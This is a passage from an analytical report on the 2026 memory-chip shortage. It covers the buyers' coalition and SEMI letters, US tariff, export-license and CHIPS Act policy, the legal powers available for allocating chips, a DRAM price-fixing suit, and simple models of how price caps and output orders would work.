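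Micron has since made it less likely. It has committed to keep making both types and is spending more than $2 billion at Manassas, where it plans to quadruple DDR4 output. Its Korean rivals have promised much less. Samsung reportedly plans to wind down its car-grade versions in early 2027, though it may delay this, and SK hynix has announced nothing for cars beyond 2026. American carmakers could end up depending on Micron alone for the old chips.

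Makers of medical devices may need both new firmware, the built-in software that runs the hardware, and fresh FDA approval when they change a device. The buyers' coalition and SEMI both want faster approvals, which suggests that the problem is real. Neither gives an example of a delayed device, so the scale of the problem is unknown.

### The coalition's letter

Four of the nine trade associations that signed the 3 June letter represent internet, cable and telecoms companies: NCTA, ACA Connects, the rural broadband association NTCA and the Telecommunications Industry Association. AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association represent makers of medical equipment, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation represents carmakers. The other two, the National Retail Federation and the Retail Industry Leaders Association, represent retailers. None of the nine mainly represents phone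 or PC makers, so the retail associations come closest to representing the people who buy those devices.

The coalition names four kinds of harm:

- Consumer electronics and other computer equipment cost more.
- Companies pay much more to build, maintain and upgrade internet and telecoms networks.
- Production of cars, medical devices and other goods is at risk.
- Federal contractors, especially small businesses, may deliver late on government orders.

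It gives no figures for any of them, though some existed, at least for phones. That week Counterpoint forecast that phone makers worldwide would ship 1.08 billion phones in 2026, down 13.9 percent from 2025, with the cheapest models hit hardest, according to Insurance Journal's *Automakers, Retailers Warn Memory-Chip Shortage Is Impacting Prices* (2026). That would be about 175 million fewer phones. The Commerce and Treasury departments did not immediately comment on the letter.

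Seven weeks later, in a letter from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, Representative Ro Khanna asked Lutnick how he planned to deal with the trade groups' concerns and requested an answer by 15 August. Khanna wrote mainly about households. He blamed the shortage partly on the administration's handling of chip subsidies but did not ask it to reserve chips for anyone.

### Where the coalition and SEMI agree

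The coalition makes seven requests. Most of them have a close match in SEMI's letter of 1 July.

| Subject | Buyers' coalition | SEMI |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Expand memory production faster in the US and allied countries | Speed up US production and get more memory from allies and partners |
| Trade deals | Use partners' commitments on supply chains and investment | Use trade agreements to increase memory supply and secure materials |
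| Regulation | Remove barriers to new capacity at home and abroad | Relax rules that hold back US capacity, and ease permitting |
| Redesigned products | Approve regulated products faster and allow for changed hardware and software | Have the FDA speed up approval of medical devices with newer memory |
| Public money | See whether the CHIPS Act and similar programs can serve the coalition's aims | Extend and widen the 48D credit, and add short-term tax relief |
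| Who gets the chips | Ensure that capacity "adequately serves all segments of the market" | No request, but a warning against distorting "capacity decisions" |
| Monitoring | Closely track supply and demand | No request |

The disagreement is over who gets the chips. The coalition wants officials to work with chipmakers and buyers to "assess steps". It does not define "adequately" or ask for a price cap, an export limit or an order to any company. An optimistic reader could conclude it only wants enough new factories to supply everybody.

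The request about the CHIPS Act makes that reading less likely. The coalition wants the administration to examine whether the program can advance "the above objectives", and one of them is serving all segments of the market. The government could, for example, give a grant for a new fab on condition that the company sells part of its output to makers of cars or medical devices. This would steer capacity without an emergency order, and SEMI would presumably count it as a distortion. The coalition does not explicitly propose such a condition, but it complains that the shortage has come despite large public investments meant to prevent one. Tews had already suggested checking whether subsidized chipmakers' move toward AI memory fits the purposes of the law.

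### Was SEMI answering the buyers?

Press reports present SEMI's letter as a response to political pressure. The Next Web mentions Moreno's call to put American buyers first, and SiliconANGLE discusses the letter alongside rising prices for car memory and Apple devices. Neither mentions the coalition, though there is better evidence linking the letter to it.

Some of the wording in the two letters is nearly the same. The coalition wants to "increase the aggregate stock of global memory supply", while SEMI wants to "increase the aggregate supply of global memory resources". SEMI wrote four weeks after the coalition, and its four addressees included both of the coalition's. SEMI also asked for faster approval of medical devices, an unusual request from an association of chipmakers and their suppliers. This suggests that SEMI had read the coalition's letter, which came from a group that includes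 two medical device associations.

The connection with Moreno is based on timing and subject. SEMI mentions the car industry only in passing, and its warning about "capacity decisions" could apply equally to his request or the coalition's.

SEMI probably had other purposes too. It had been campaigning for the 48D credit before the coalition wrote, and neither the coalition nor Moreno had addressed the secretaries of state and war. Most likely, SEMI took up the requests its members could accept, added some of its own and warned against the one it disliked.

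### Should the highest bidder get the chips?

The argument for intervention starts from unequal wealth. Scarce memory goes to whoever can pay most, and Tews points out that AI companies have more money than carmakers, appliance makers, medical device makers or defense contractors. AI companies also pay extra for multi-year contracts, so later buyers may find much of the future supply already sold. CSIS describes large technology companies as able to afford the prices and secure more supply, while consumer electronics companies and their customers only lose.

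High prices alone do not justify intervention. If a cloud company's orders raise the price of a chip by $10, Ford pays $10 more and the memory maker receives $10 more. Washington might still object because most of that money goes to Samsung and SK hynix in South Korea. But the country as a whole is worse off only if somebody suffers a loss that none of the bidders takes into account.

A carmaker that cannot get a chip will bid no more than the profit it would lose on the unfinished car. Its bid will not include the wages its workers would lose or the orders its seat supplier would lose. A maker of heart monitors bids according to what hospitals pay for them, which may be less than they are worth to the patients who have to wait. In these cases a chip can go to a data center even though it would have done more good elsewhere, and the market price does not reflect that loss.

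Opponents can reply that the highest bidder may also put the chips to the most valuable use. Cloud companies pay so much because they expect to recover the money from their customers, who include hospitals, laboratories and carmakers. Delaying a data center therefore also hurts people, though they are harder to identify than furloughed workers in Ohio. The coalition itself says that AI offers the promise of "generational technological advances". An official who reserved chips for one industry would have to weigh its needs against these benefits and against other industries' claims that they are essential too.

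The reply is convincing in the case of carmakers, at least while the old chips remain on sale. A company that would lose a car sale for lack of a few hundred dollars' worth of memory can afford to outbid nearly anyone, and it can also sign a long contract. Quartz (2026) reported that General Motors and Micron had announced a supply agreement on 1 July, the date on SEMI's letter. Mishra (2026) reported in *Ford signs long-term chip supply deal with Micron, following GM* that Ford followed within a week.

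The reply works less well for people who buy cheap phones. Suppose a phone contains $20 of memory and $80 of other parts. If the price of memory quadruples, the parts cost $160 instead of $100, and the maker may drop the model. A family with a low income may be unable to pay the difference even if it needs the phone badly. AI companies are bidding partly with investors' money in the hope of future revenue, and if that revenue does not come, the chips will have gone to the wrong buyers.

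Small companies have a similar problem. A rural broadband provider or a small federal contractor buys too little to interest Micron in a contract, and has far less to offer than General Motors. Moreno wanted to put carmakers first, although they are among the buyers best able to secure their own supply. The coalition's request to serve "all segments" would cover small companies and buyers of cheap phones, but it leaves the administration to work out how to serve them.

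## The Trump administration's position: what it has done and what powers it has

The Trump administration had been trying to change the memory market since January 2026, months before the carmakers, the retailers and SEMI wrote to it. It used tariffs and threats of more tariffs to push memory makers to build factories in the United States. It also told companies selling certain AI chips to China that they had to put American customers first. It has done very little about who gets ordinary memory within the United States.

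### Lutnick's choice for memory makers

On 16 January Micron broke ground on a $100 billion complex of fabs near Syracuse, New York. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attended the ceremony and told reporters that everyone who wanted to build memory had two choices: "They can pay a 100% tariff, or they can build in America," according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick Says Some Korean, Taiwanese Firms Risk 100% Chip Tariffs* (2026). He then said, "That's industrial policy," according to PC Gamer's *Spraying kerosene over the DRAM inferno*.

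In practice, Lutnick was talking about Samsung and SK hynix, since Micron had just started to build. He did not say when the tariff would begin or how much a company would have to build to avoid it.

Lutnick's tariff threat is most useful to him if he doesn't carry it out, since doing so would be awkward during a shortage. The American importer pays the tariff. In a glut, a Korean maker might cut its price to keep the customer, but in 2026 it could sell the chip in another country instead. At the spot price of late November, a 100 percent tariff would raise an American company's cost for a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip from about $60 to about $120. The company might have to pay that for years, since a fab that Samsung decided on in January 2026 would probably not ship chips before 2029.

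### A 25 percent tariff that memory chips do not pay

Two days before the ceremony, President Trump had imposed an actual chip tariff, though a much smaller one. He used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. His proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), cites dependence on foreign factories as the reason. The United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs.

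The tariff applies to a few AI processors. Stan (2026) explains in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* that it covers three customs categories of data processing machines and parts, but only those logic chips, which process data rather than store it, that meet certain criteria for performance and memory bandwidth. The White House named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, according to *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* (Tom's Hardware). Importers pay no tariff on separate DRAM chips, and they pay it on HBM only when the HBM is already part of a covered processor.

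Even the covered processors are exempt if the buyer uses them in an American data center. Similar exemptions cover research, startups, repairs, government, and consumer and industrial products. The law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the tariff as applying to products not intended for use in the United States. The tariff therefore falls mainly on processors that enter the country and leave again, such as H200s on their way to China.

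The data center exemption affects memory buyers indirectly. In June the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a lobby whose members include Amazon and Google, estimated the effects of removing it. Stan reports that the estimate was a cost of $90 billion a year and 243,000 jobs lost, with about $450 billion of planned capacity canceled, delayed or moved abroad. The association's members own data centers, so they have a strong incentive to produce a high estimate. But if it is even roughly right, the exemption also sustains much of the demand that has made memory scarce, and phone makers, who need memory too, might not object if some data centers were canceled.

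Trump called this tariff the first phase of a plan. For the second phase, Lutnick had recommended broader chip tariffs at a "significant" rate after trade talks ended. An offset program would favor companies that invest in American chip production. This would formalize the choice he gave the memory makers. Under Section 232, the president may take other measures if talks produce no agreement within 180 days, a period that ended on 13 July.

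The proclamation also required Lutnick to update Trump on the market for data center chips by 1 July. Stan wrote on 27 August that the Commerce Department had not published the update and that data center operators were working from an assumption. But Trump had not ordered anyone to publish it, so Lutnick may well have delivered it to him on time.

### American AI customers first

On 13 January the Commerce Department changed its policy on licenses to export advanced AI processors to China. A company that wants to sell Nvidia's H200 there must now certify that the exports will not delay any existing or new order from an American customer for the company's advanced chips. It must also certify that the exports will not take up foundry capacity that would otherwise produce equally or more advanced chips for American users. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs.

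A day later, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026), praised the rule in a letter to Lutnick but said that the DRAM shortage might make it impossible to satisfy. The H200 uses the same HBM3E as the newer Blackwell processors, which American companies want. Moolenaar cited reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s while Nvidia had about 700,000 available. Nvidia would have to make the rest with scarce memory. He asked for a briefing by 25 January on how HBM3E supply affects license decisions.

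The amount of memory is large. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM3E:

- The missing 1.3 million processors would need about 183 million gigabytes.
- At three wafers of HBM for every wafer of conventional DRAM, the same wafers could have produced about 550 million gigabytes of conventional DRAM.
- That is enough for about 69 million phones with 8 gigabytes each.

The second half of the certification does not cover this problem, because Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make HBM in their own memory fabs, not in foundries. The first half might cover it, because Nvidia would have delayed an American order if it put HBM3E into H200s for China and then delivered Blackwell processors to Texas late. Moolenaar's reading is reasonable, but it depends on how strictly officials check.

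The rule is the administration's closest equivalent to the "domestic demand first" policy that Senator Moreno requested for car chips in April. The rule protects the customers who order advanced chips from the exporter, who in Nvidia's case are mostly AI companies. If Nvidia sold fewer H200s to China, the HBM would probably go into processors for American data centers, and phone makers would get none of those 550 million gigabytes unless the memory makers moved wafers back to conventional DRAM.

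### The plan to tax laptops, consoles and servers

In early July, about a week after SEMI's letter, Lutnick called on Samsung to expand memory production in the United States, according to *US government wants Samsung to make more memory chips in the country* (Farooqui, 2026). Samsung and SK had only just announced large investments in South Korea, according to *Samsung, SK face new pressure to expand investment in US* (Lee, 2026).

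In late August Politico, citing eight unnamed sources, reported a more detailed plan, which Tom's Hardware summarized. The administration was considering tariffs on products that contain chips, including laptops, game consoles and data center servers. Lutnick favored letting each chipmaker import a certain quantity duty-free, depending on how much production it had committed to in the United States. Commerce officials had said privately that the January exemptions might not continue. The sources expected a phase-in period and said the plan could still change substantially.

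Suppose a memory maker sells 100 million chips a year to American customers and commits to making 20 million in the United States. If the quota equals the commitment, importers pay no duty on 20 million chips and the full rate on the other 80 million. The outcome depends heavily on the ratio of quota to commitment, which Politico did not report. If the quota were five times the commitment, importers would pay no duty on any of the 100 million chips.

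A tariff on memory chips alone would miss much of the memory that Americans buy, which arrives inside phones, laptops and servers assembled in Asia. Taxing those finished products would close this gap, but it would also raise prices for the retailers and households who had asked Washington for help with high prices. The January tariff exempts consumer uses.

Lutnick confirmed the main idea on 2 September, when he told CNBC, "If you build in America, we will give you tariff relief," according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). Asked whether he favored tying relief for foreign companies to their American investment, he said that was "exactly right". The Korea Times' *Cheong Wa Dae says no details finalized after Lutnick's remarks* (2026) reported that South Korea's presidential office said the next day that no details had been finalized. Wang's *US chip tariffs raise stakes for Samsung,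 SK Hynix's US memory plans* (2026) reported that the two governments were discussing chip investments as part of wider negotiations.

### Khanna's charge

In his letter of 22 July, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, blamed Lutnick's department for part of the shortage. Under President Biden, the department had awarded CHIPS Act grants of $458 million to SK hynix for a plant in Indiana and $4.74 billion to Samsung for plants in Texas. Khanna cited press reports that the companies had not received all the money and that the department was delaying some awards, considering canceling some, or asking for shares in the companies in return. He argued that this had undermined a stable investment environment and, with it, the capital companies need to build.

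The charge that Commerce made the investment climate worse is plausible, but the charge that it helped cause the present shortage is weak. Khanna writes in his own letter that Samsung's grant was for advanced logic chips, not memory. *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) reports that SK hynix's Indiana plant will package HBM and is due to start mass production only in the second half of 2029. Even if Lutnick had paid out all the money on his first day in office, neither project would have added any DRAM wafers in 2026.

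The sums are also small compared with what memory makers now earn. TrendForce's figures put SK hynix's DRAM revenue at about $55 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $600 million a day, which is more than the whole Indiana grant. SK hynix broke ground in Indiana in August, a month after Khanna's letter, despite the uncertainty about incentives.

The Trump administration kept the largest CHIPS Act award for American memory chip production, which went to Micron. The Department of Commerce promised Micron up to $6.165 billion in December 2024 for three fabs in Idaho and New York. Under Lutnick, the department added up to $275 million when Micron raised its planned American investment to $200 billion.

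Khanna's argument is stronger for the next shortage, because unreliable grants could discourage companies from building the fabs of the 2030s. He also wrote that experts had been warning the department of a memory crisis for two years. That period began in July 2024, when Biden was still president.

It is unclear whether Lutnick ever answered the letter.

### Accusing Korea of overcapacity

In November the administration accused South Korea of building too many chip factories. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) determined that 14 economies had unreasonable practices that led to excess manufacturing capacity. It acted under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign trade practices. The administration has relied on that law since February, when the Supreme Court ruled its "reciprocal" tariffs illegal, according to *美, 과잉생산 관세...한국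 15% 상한 유지 25% 인상 가능성 열어둬* (정, 2026).

In Korea's case, USTR complained about a planned chip cluster in the southwest of the country. *South Korea Pushes Back as US Threatens 25% Tariffs Over Chip Buildout* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Samsung and SK hynix have each pledged 400 trillion won, about $300 billion, to build a total of four fabs there. *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity* (Lee, 2026) reports that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said such projects were "not responding to actual demand" and increased supply overseas without increasing consumption there. It also reports the Korean trade ministry's reply that companies and market demand drive the investments.

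President Lee Jae Myung answered that the world had a shortage of chips, not a glut. He is plainly right about memory in 2026. SEMI and the buyers' coalition had both asked Washington for more memory from allied countries, but Greer was objecting to it. He could reply that fabs planned now will open around 2030, perhaps during the next bust. But the administration wants Samsung and SK hynix to build fabs in America, which would add to the same world supply, and the location would hardly matter if overcapacity were the real worry. Lee Jong-hwan, who teaches semiconductor engineering at Sangmyung University in Korea, thinks the criticism partly reflects Washington's wish for more chip investment.

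USTR proposed a 15 percent tariff ceiling for Korean goods, which already face a 12.5 percent tariff over forced labor. The new duty could therefore add at most 2.5 percentage points, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling* (2026). The rate could rise to 25 percent if talks fail or Korea breaks its commitments. USTR is accepting written comments until 5 January 2027 and plans hearings from 25 January.

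정 reports that chips are exempt from the proposed duty because they come under Section 232. If the exemption covers all chips, Korean DRAM would escape both tariffs for now, since the January Section 232 tariff does not cover memory either. Korea would then be penalized for its chip factories mainly through duties on other goods.

### Licenses against factories

The clearest loss of memory investment in the autumn came from a different policy, export licensing. Solidigm, a subsidiary of SK hynix that makes NAND flash, had planned to spend about $45 billion on two plants in Marcy, New York. It dropped the plan after SK hynix struggled to get US licenses to ship more American chipmaking machines to its fab in Dalian, China. Lee explains in the article on the tariff crossfire that SK hynix wanted to expand in Dalian and use revenue from NAND sales to help finance the New York plants. Washington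 had not granted the licenses by 6 December.

The New York plants would have been what Lutnick had demanded, and would have cost about eleven times as much as the $4 billion Indiana project. Officials may have had good security reasons to refuse machines for a Chinese fab, but the refusal made the American fabs harder to pay for. The refusal may not have been the only obstacle, since NAND prices had started to weaken by November, and in October SK hynix had postponed Solidigm's stock market listing because of market volatility.

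At a groundbreaking in Arizona on 4 December for TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry company, Trump warned that companies without American factories could face tariffs of up to 300 percent, depending on the industry. Lee's account two days later mentions no new memory tariff and no new agreement with the Korean makers. Lutnick had given Samsung and SK hynix a choice eleven months earlier, and it was still being raised with them.

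### No price cap, but a curious comparison

In these statements, Trump, Lutnick and Greer talked about where companies build and what tariffs importers pay. None of them proposed capping memory prices, ordering companies to produce more of one kind of chip, or reserving a share for carmakers. It is unclear whether any of the four secretaries replied to SEMI. Lutnick's July appeal to Samsung repeated a demand he had made in January, so it may not have been a reply.

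In the September interview, Lutnick came closer to suggesting a price policy than he may have intended. He pointed to the administration's deals with drug companies, which he said got tariff relief if they built in America and "did MFN". Under these "most favored nation" terms, companies promised Americans prices no higher than those in other rich countries. "So that's what you should look for in semiconductors," Lutnick concluded.

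He probably did not mean to make a pricing promise part of the deal for memory makers, though that is the literal meaning of his words. The rest of the interview was about factories, and MFN pricing would achieve little for memory. American patients had been paying far more than foreigners for the same medicine, whereas memory sells at similar prices around the world.

SEMI's warning nevertheless seems to cover something the administration has been doing. A tariff quota that depends on a company's American output is meant to change the company's decisions about capacity. SEMI warned against distorting those decisions but did not mention that the Commerce Department was already trying to do so.

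### What the law allows

The powers available to Washington differ most in how far they reach, which matters because Samsung and SK hynix make all their DRAM abroad.

| Power | What officials could do with it | Does it reach fabs in Korea? |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Put chosen orders first, or divide up the supply | No |
| Tariffs | Make imports cost more unless the maker builds in America | Only through their sales to the United States |
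| Export licenses | Set terms for selling AI processors abroad, or withhold American chipmaking machines | Yes, where a fab needs those machines |
| CHIPS Act awards | Attach terms to a grant, including shares in the company | Only if the company agrees to such terms |
| Antitrust law | Punish agreements to fix prices or limit output | Yes, if the agreement raises American prices |

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the only one of these laws designed for allocation. Under it, the president can require companies to fill orders needed for national defense before their other orders, though the customer still pays, and can divide scarce materials among users. The law defines national defense broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure, which might cover telecoms networks or hospitals. It would be much harder to justify using the law to address a shortage of pickup trucks.

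The president can use the act to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he first finds that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious hardship for civilian buyers. The act also rules out price controls unless Congress first authorizes them in a joint resolution, so a president could not cap the price of DRAM with this law alone.

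In 2018, Congress renewed the act's main powers only until 30 September 2025, so an order in December 2026 would depend on a later extension. The act's ban on price controls without Congress's approval is permanent.

An order under the act could bind Micron's Manassas plant but could not make a fab in Korea change its production. Officials could try ordering the American sales offices of Samsung and SK hynix to send carmakers the chips in stock, but the parent companies could respond by shipping those offices fewer chips. An administration that regards AI as vital to national security could use the same powers to put data centers first.

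The act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and give them a defense against antitrust claims for what they do under the agreement. The three memory makers could use one to jointly reserve chips for hospitals or carmakers, which would normally put them at risk of such claims. This is closer to what Moreno asked for than an order would be, and Korean companies could choose whether to join.

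Export controls are less suited to a shortage than the headline on Moreno's letter suggests. The 2018 export control law is mainly about national security and foreign policy, and cheap DDR4 for cars doesn't fit either purpose very well. When the government restricted exports of masks and gloves in 2020, it relied on the Defense Production Act. Export controls give the US much more power over chipmaking equipment, because fabs all over the world use American machines. The US could block an expansion in Dalian for this reason, but using the same power against fabs in Korea would only reduce the supply of memory.

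Tariffs let the president act quickly against every foreign maker that sells to Americans. They can raise the US price of Korean chips, but they cannot direct those chips to US buyers. Another trade law could stop imports altogether. In July the US International Trade Commission opened a patent case, brought by Netlist, a small Californian company, that could block imports of DDR5 server memory and HBM, according to *As Trump pushes chips onshore, Netlist's ITC memory bid could keep Samsung* (Hsiao, 2026). The president may overrule such a ban on policy grounds, and during a shortage he would have a strong reason to.

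CHIPS Act contracts let the government ask a company to reserve part of its output for certain buyers or to hand over shares, as Intel did in August 2025 when the government took a stake of about 10 percent. Such terms are easiest to add to new grants, because a company with a signed award can insist on the existing terms. But memory makers no longer need the money much. Micron's awards come to about $6.4 billion, or 3 percent of the $200 billion it plans to invest, so it could forgo them if the conditions were too expensive.

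US antitrust law can apply to Korean companies, and the Justice Department has used it against Korean memory makers. In 2005 Samsung agreed to pay a $300 million fine for fixing DRAM prices, and Hynix, now SK hynix, agreed to pay $185 million. Micron avoided prosecution by cooperating. But high prices are legal, and so is a company's independent decision to expand slowly. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit by DRAM buyers who accused the same three companies of holding back supply together in 2016 and 2017. The buyers had shown that the companies behaved alike, but had not plausibly shown an agreement between them. A case based on IDC's view that the makers are deliberately limiting output today would face the same problem without evidence of an agreement.

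## Would controls on prices or allocation deepen the shortage?

The US government could cap memory prices, decide which customers get chips, or order companies to make more. SEMI warns against all three in half a sentence, but their effects would be quite different. A price cap would probably make the shortage worse. Reserving chips for some buyers would help them but leave fewer for others, and an order to produce more would achieve little while the fabs are at full capacity.

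### A price cap when the fabs are full

Suppose, using invented numbers, that demand for memory follows the equation price = 200 − quantity. The most eager buyer would pay almost 200 for a unit, and the hundredth buyer would pay 100. The fabs are producing at their full capacity of 100 units, so the price settles at 100.

The government now caps the price at 60. Buyers want 140 units at that price, but the fabs still make 100, leaving a shortage of 40 units.

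The cap also changes who gets the chips. Before the cap, they went to buyers willing to pay between 100 and 200, or 150 on average. If sellers now pick customers at random from everyone willing to pay at least 60, that average drops to 130.

- The chips' total value to their users falls from 15,000 to 13,000.
- The sellers take in 6,000 instead of 10,000.
- Buyers pay 4,000 less for chips that are worth 2,000 less to them, so as a group they gain 2,000.

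Buyers as a whole might therefore favor the cap, even though some of the chips go to people who need them less. "Value" here means what somebody would pay, which is a poor measure of how badly a family needs a cheap phone.

The cap does more harm later, when it stops companies from building new fabs. Suppose they build only if they expect a price of at least 80. Without the cap, they keep building until output reaches 120 units and the price falls to 80. With the cap at 60, nobody builds and output stays at 100, so SEMI's warning is right in this case.

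A higher cap does less harm. With a cap of 90, only 10 units of demand go unmet, and a company that needs a price of 80 might still build, unless it was counting on boom prices above 90 to make up for the busts. To set a harmless cap, officials would have to know the makers' costs and how bad the next bust will be, and the makers would have a strong incentive to exaggerate both.

An American price cap would also apply only to US sales, while memory chips are sold worldwide. Samsung and SK hynix make their DRAM abroad, and Micron makes less than 2 percent of its memory in the United States, according to CSIS. If a chip sold for $60 in the United States and $100 in Germany, all three companies would send as few as they could to the United States. American buyers would run short right away, long before a canceled fab reduced supply. The cap would also not cover memory that arrives inside finished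 phones and laptops.

### A price cap when the seller is holding back

Economics textbooks also describe a case in which a price cap increases supply. Suppose one company controls the whole market, each unit costs it 40 to make, and it has plenty of spare capacity. Demand follows the same rule as before.

| Units sold | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 130 | 6,300 |
| 80 | 120 | 6,400 |
| 90 | 110 | 6,300 |
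| 120 | 80 | 4,800 |

The company earns the most by selling 80 units at 120. It could make many more at a profit, but it would have to lower the price of every unit to sell them.

A cap at 80 removes that reason for holding back. The company now gets 80 a unit whether it sells 80 units or 120, and it earns a profit of 40 on each. So it sells 120, which is everything buyers want at that price. Output rises by half and the price falls by a third.

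A price cap can raise output only until the company has used up its spare capacity. If its fabs could make no more than 100 units, the same cap would raise output from 80 to 100 and leave 20 units of demand unmet.

The memory market also has three large makers instead of one. If each independently chose its most profitable output, each would make 40 units, for a total of 120 at a price of 80. A company that cut back to 30 would raise the price to 90, but its own profit would fall from 1,600 to 1,500. With fabs for only 100 units, three independent rivals would therefore run them all at full capacity. In this example, a price cap can increase output only if the makers are holding back together, through a secret agreement or by watching each other.

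Real demand for memory probably reacts much less to price in the short run than it does here. This makes holding back output more tempting, since a small cut then raises the price a lot.

### Are the makers holding back?

SEMI says the memory makers' fabs are full, while IDC calls supply "more controlled than constrained" and says the makers are not "racing to fill every wafer". Taken literally, these statements contradict each other. Neither organization gives the fabs' utilization rate (the share of capacity in use), which would settle the matter.

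The makers were not holding back finished chips. DRAM stocks fell from 9.5 weeks of supply in July 2025 to three weeks in early December, according to *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (Burch, 2026), an essay from an investment firm's research arm.

The fall in stocks also helps to explain growth in DRAM shipments that looks suspiciously low. Counterpoint's data show shipments only about 4 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while Micron had forecast growth of about 20 percent for the year. In the autumn of 2025 the industry was selling partly from stock. A year later it had much less to draw on, so production probably grew faster than shipments. The shift to HBM also held shipments back.

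High profit margins are weak evidence that chipmakers are holding back supply, because a shortage produces high margins whether or not they are. In June 2026 Micron forecast a gross margin of about 86 percent for its next quarter. At that margin, a chip that costs $14 to make sells for $100. Buyers can reasonably find this outrageous, but an outsider who saw only the margin could not tell whether a producer was withholding supply or running its fabs at capacity. In the example with full fabs, a unit that costs 40 sells for 100, a margin of 60 percent, while the monopolist charges 120, a margin of 67 percent.

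If a price cap cut Micron's prices in half, its margin would fall from 86 percent to about 72 percent. The company would still have no reason to shut down an existing fab, so most of the harm would come from fabs it did not build and chips it sold elsewhere.

The makers are also spending heavily. Bloomberg's *Samsung to Invest Record $73 Billion in AI Chip Comeback Bid* (2026) reports that Samsung raised its investment in chip capacity and research by 22 percent this year, though not all of that is for memory. PBS's *South Korean tech giants will invest $518 billion in chip plants* (2026) describes a much larger plan that Samsung and SK hynix announced in June. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38* projects that DRAM capacity will grow by 50 percent between 2026 and 2028 and reports that the expansion has been brought forward by more than six months. This faster building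 strongly suggests that the companies are not trying to keep memory scarce for years.

Memory makers may have been too cautious earlier. *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes the industry as wary of investing too much and causing another collapse. Most likely, the makers filled their existing fabs but were slow to order new ones until prices had risen several times over.

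If so, IDC is right about restraint, but a price cap would still be a mistake. A cap can lead companies to make chips they have the capacity for but have chosen not to make, but it can't replace the output of fabs that nobody built in 2024.

Some capacity is idle, but for a different reason. Memory makers normally sell their old machines to smaller manufacturers when they upgrade. Burch writes that Korean companies have been storing working machines instead, because they fear American retaliation if the machines end up with companies close to China. The Internet Governance Project's *Thank the China Hawks for Higher Prices of Digital Devices* (2026) argues more broadly that American trade controls removed a key source of extra capacity. Washington could bring the stored machines back into use by saying clearly who may buy them.

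### The price-fixing lawsuit

A week before SEMI's letter, American consumers sued Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, accusing them of conspiring to fix the supply and price of DRAM. The complaint alleges that the companies "simultaneously cut production, coordinated a pivot to HBM" and locked up supplies of conventional DRAM, according to MLex's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron accused in US of fixing DRAM prices* (2026). TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Face U.S. Class-Action Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the 17 plaintiffs date the restrictions to 2022. The plaintiffs want the court to stop the companies from controlling supply and to award triple damages (Financial News, 2026).

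Memory sales had fallen by almost a third by the end of 2022, as the last bust began, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron team up to block memory hoarding* (2026). This weakens the claim that chipmakers began conspiring to cut production that year, because companies losing money on their chips have reason to make fewer of them without conspiring.

The plaintiffs also point to Micron's decision to close Crucial, its consumer memory brand, while prices were soaring. Micron said in December 2025 that it wanted to supply its "larger, strategic customers" instead. This hurt people who build their own PCs, but closing a brand does not reduce the supply of bits. The plaintiffs' claim that the makers coordinated an exit from DDR4 is a poor fit for Micron, which is expanding DDR4 production in Virginia.

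By the third quarter of 2026, conventional DRAM had become so expensive that a wafer of it brought in roughly as much as a wafer of HBM, or more. A company acting purely in its own interest would then have been tempted to move some wafers back to conventional DRAM, and the plaintiffs would do better to ask why the three makers did not. Long contracts with Nvidia could explain it, and so could an understanding among the makers. Internal emails might show which, but the plaintiffs will probably see those only if the case survives its first test.

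MLex's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron move to dismiss US DRAM price-fixing claims* (2026) reports that the companies asked the court in September to dismiss the case, calling it a repeat of claims that an appeals court had already rejected.

The buyers claimed that in 2016 and 2017 Micron and SK hynix cut investment and production shortly after Samsung did, according to Midpage's summary of *Indirect Purchaser v. Samsung Electronics*. They lost because they didn't show signs of an agreement, which they needed because American law lets each company watch its rivals and hold back in the hope that they will do the same.

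So the makers could win in court and still be restraining supply. A price cap would work equally well whether or not the restraint was legal, provided the makers had spare capacity.

South Korea's trade ministry and Fair Trade Commission also plan to inspect the markets for DRAM, PCs and laptops and to "take strict measures" against any illegal activity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Korean government to take action over soaring DRAM costs*. The inspections seem to target PC sellers at least as much as Samsung and SK hynix.

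### Ordering companies to make more

An output order would help in the monopoly example. If the government told the company to make 120 units, the price would fall to 80, just as it would under the cap. But if the fabs are full, the order can only change what the existing lines make for the first year or two.

Chipmakers can switch some production lines from one type of memory to another. Samsung said in November 2025 that it would move some production from NAND flash to DRAM, according to Burch. Officials could demand more such shifts, but these would reduce the supply of NAND flash and hurt its buyers. The harm would be smaller now than a year ago because NAND prices have begun to weaken.

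The effect would depend largely on how the order was written. A target measured in bits, unlike one measured in wafers, would push makers out of HBM, which yields few bits per wafer. A maker could also meet a target in bits with large DDR5 chips for servers and leave carmakers waiting for DDR4. Officials would need a separate target for each type of chip and would have to revise the targets whenever demand changed.

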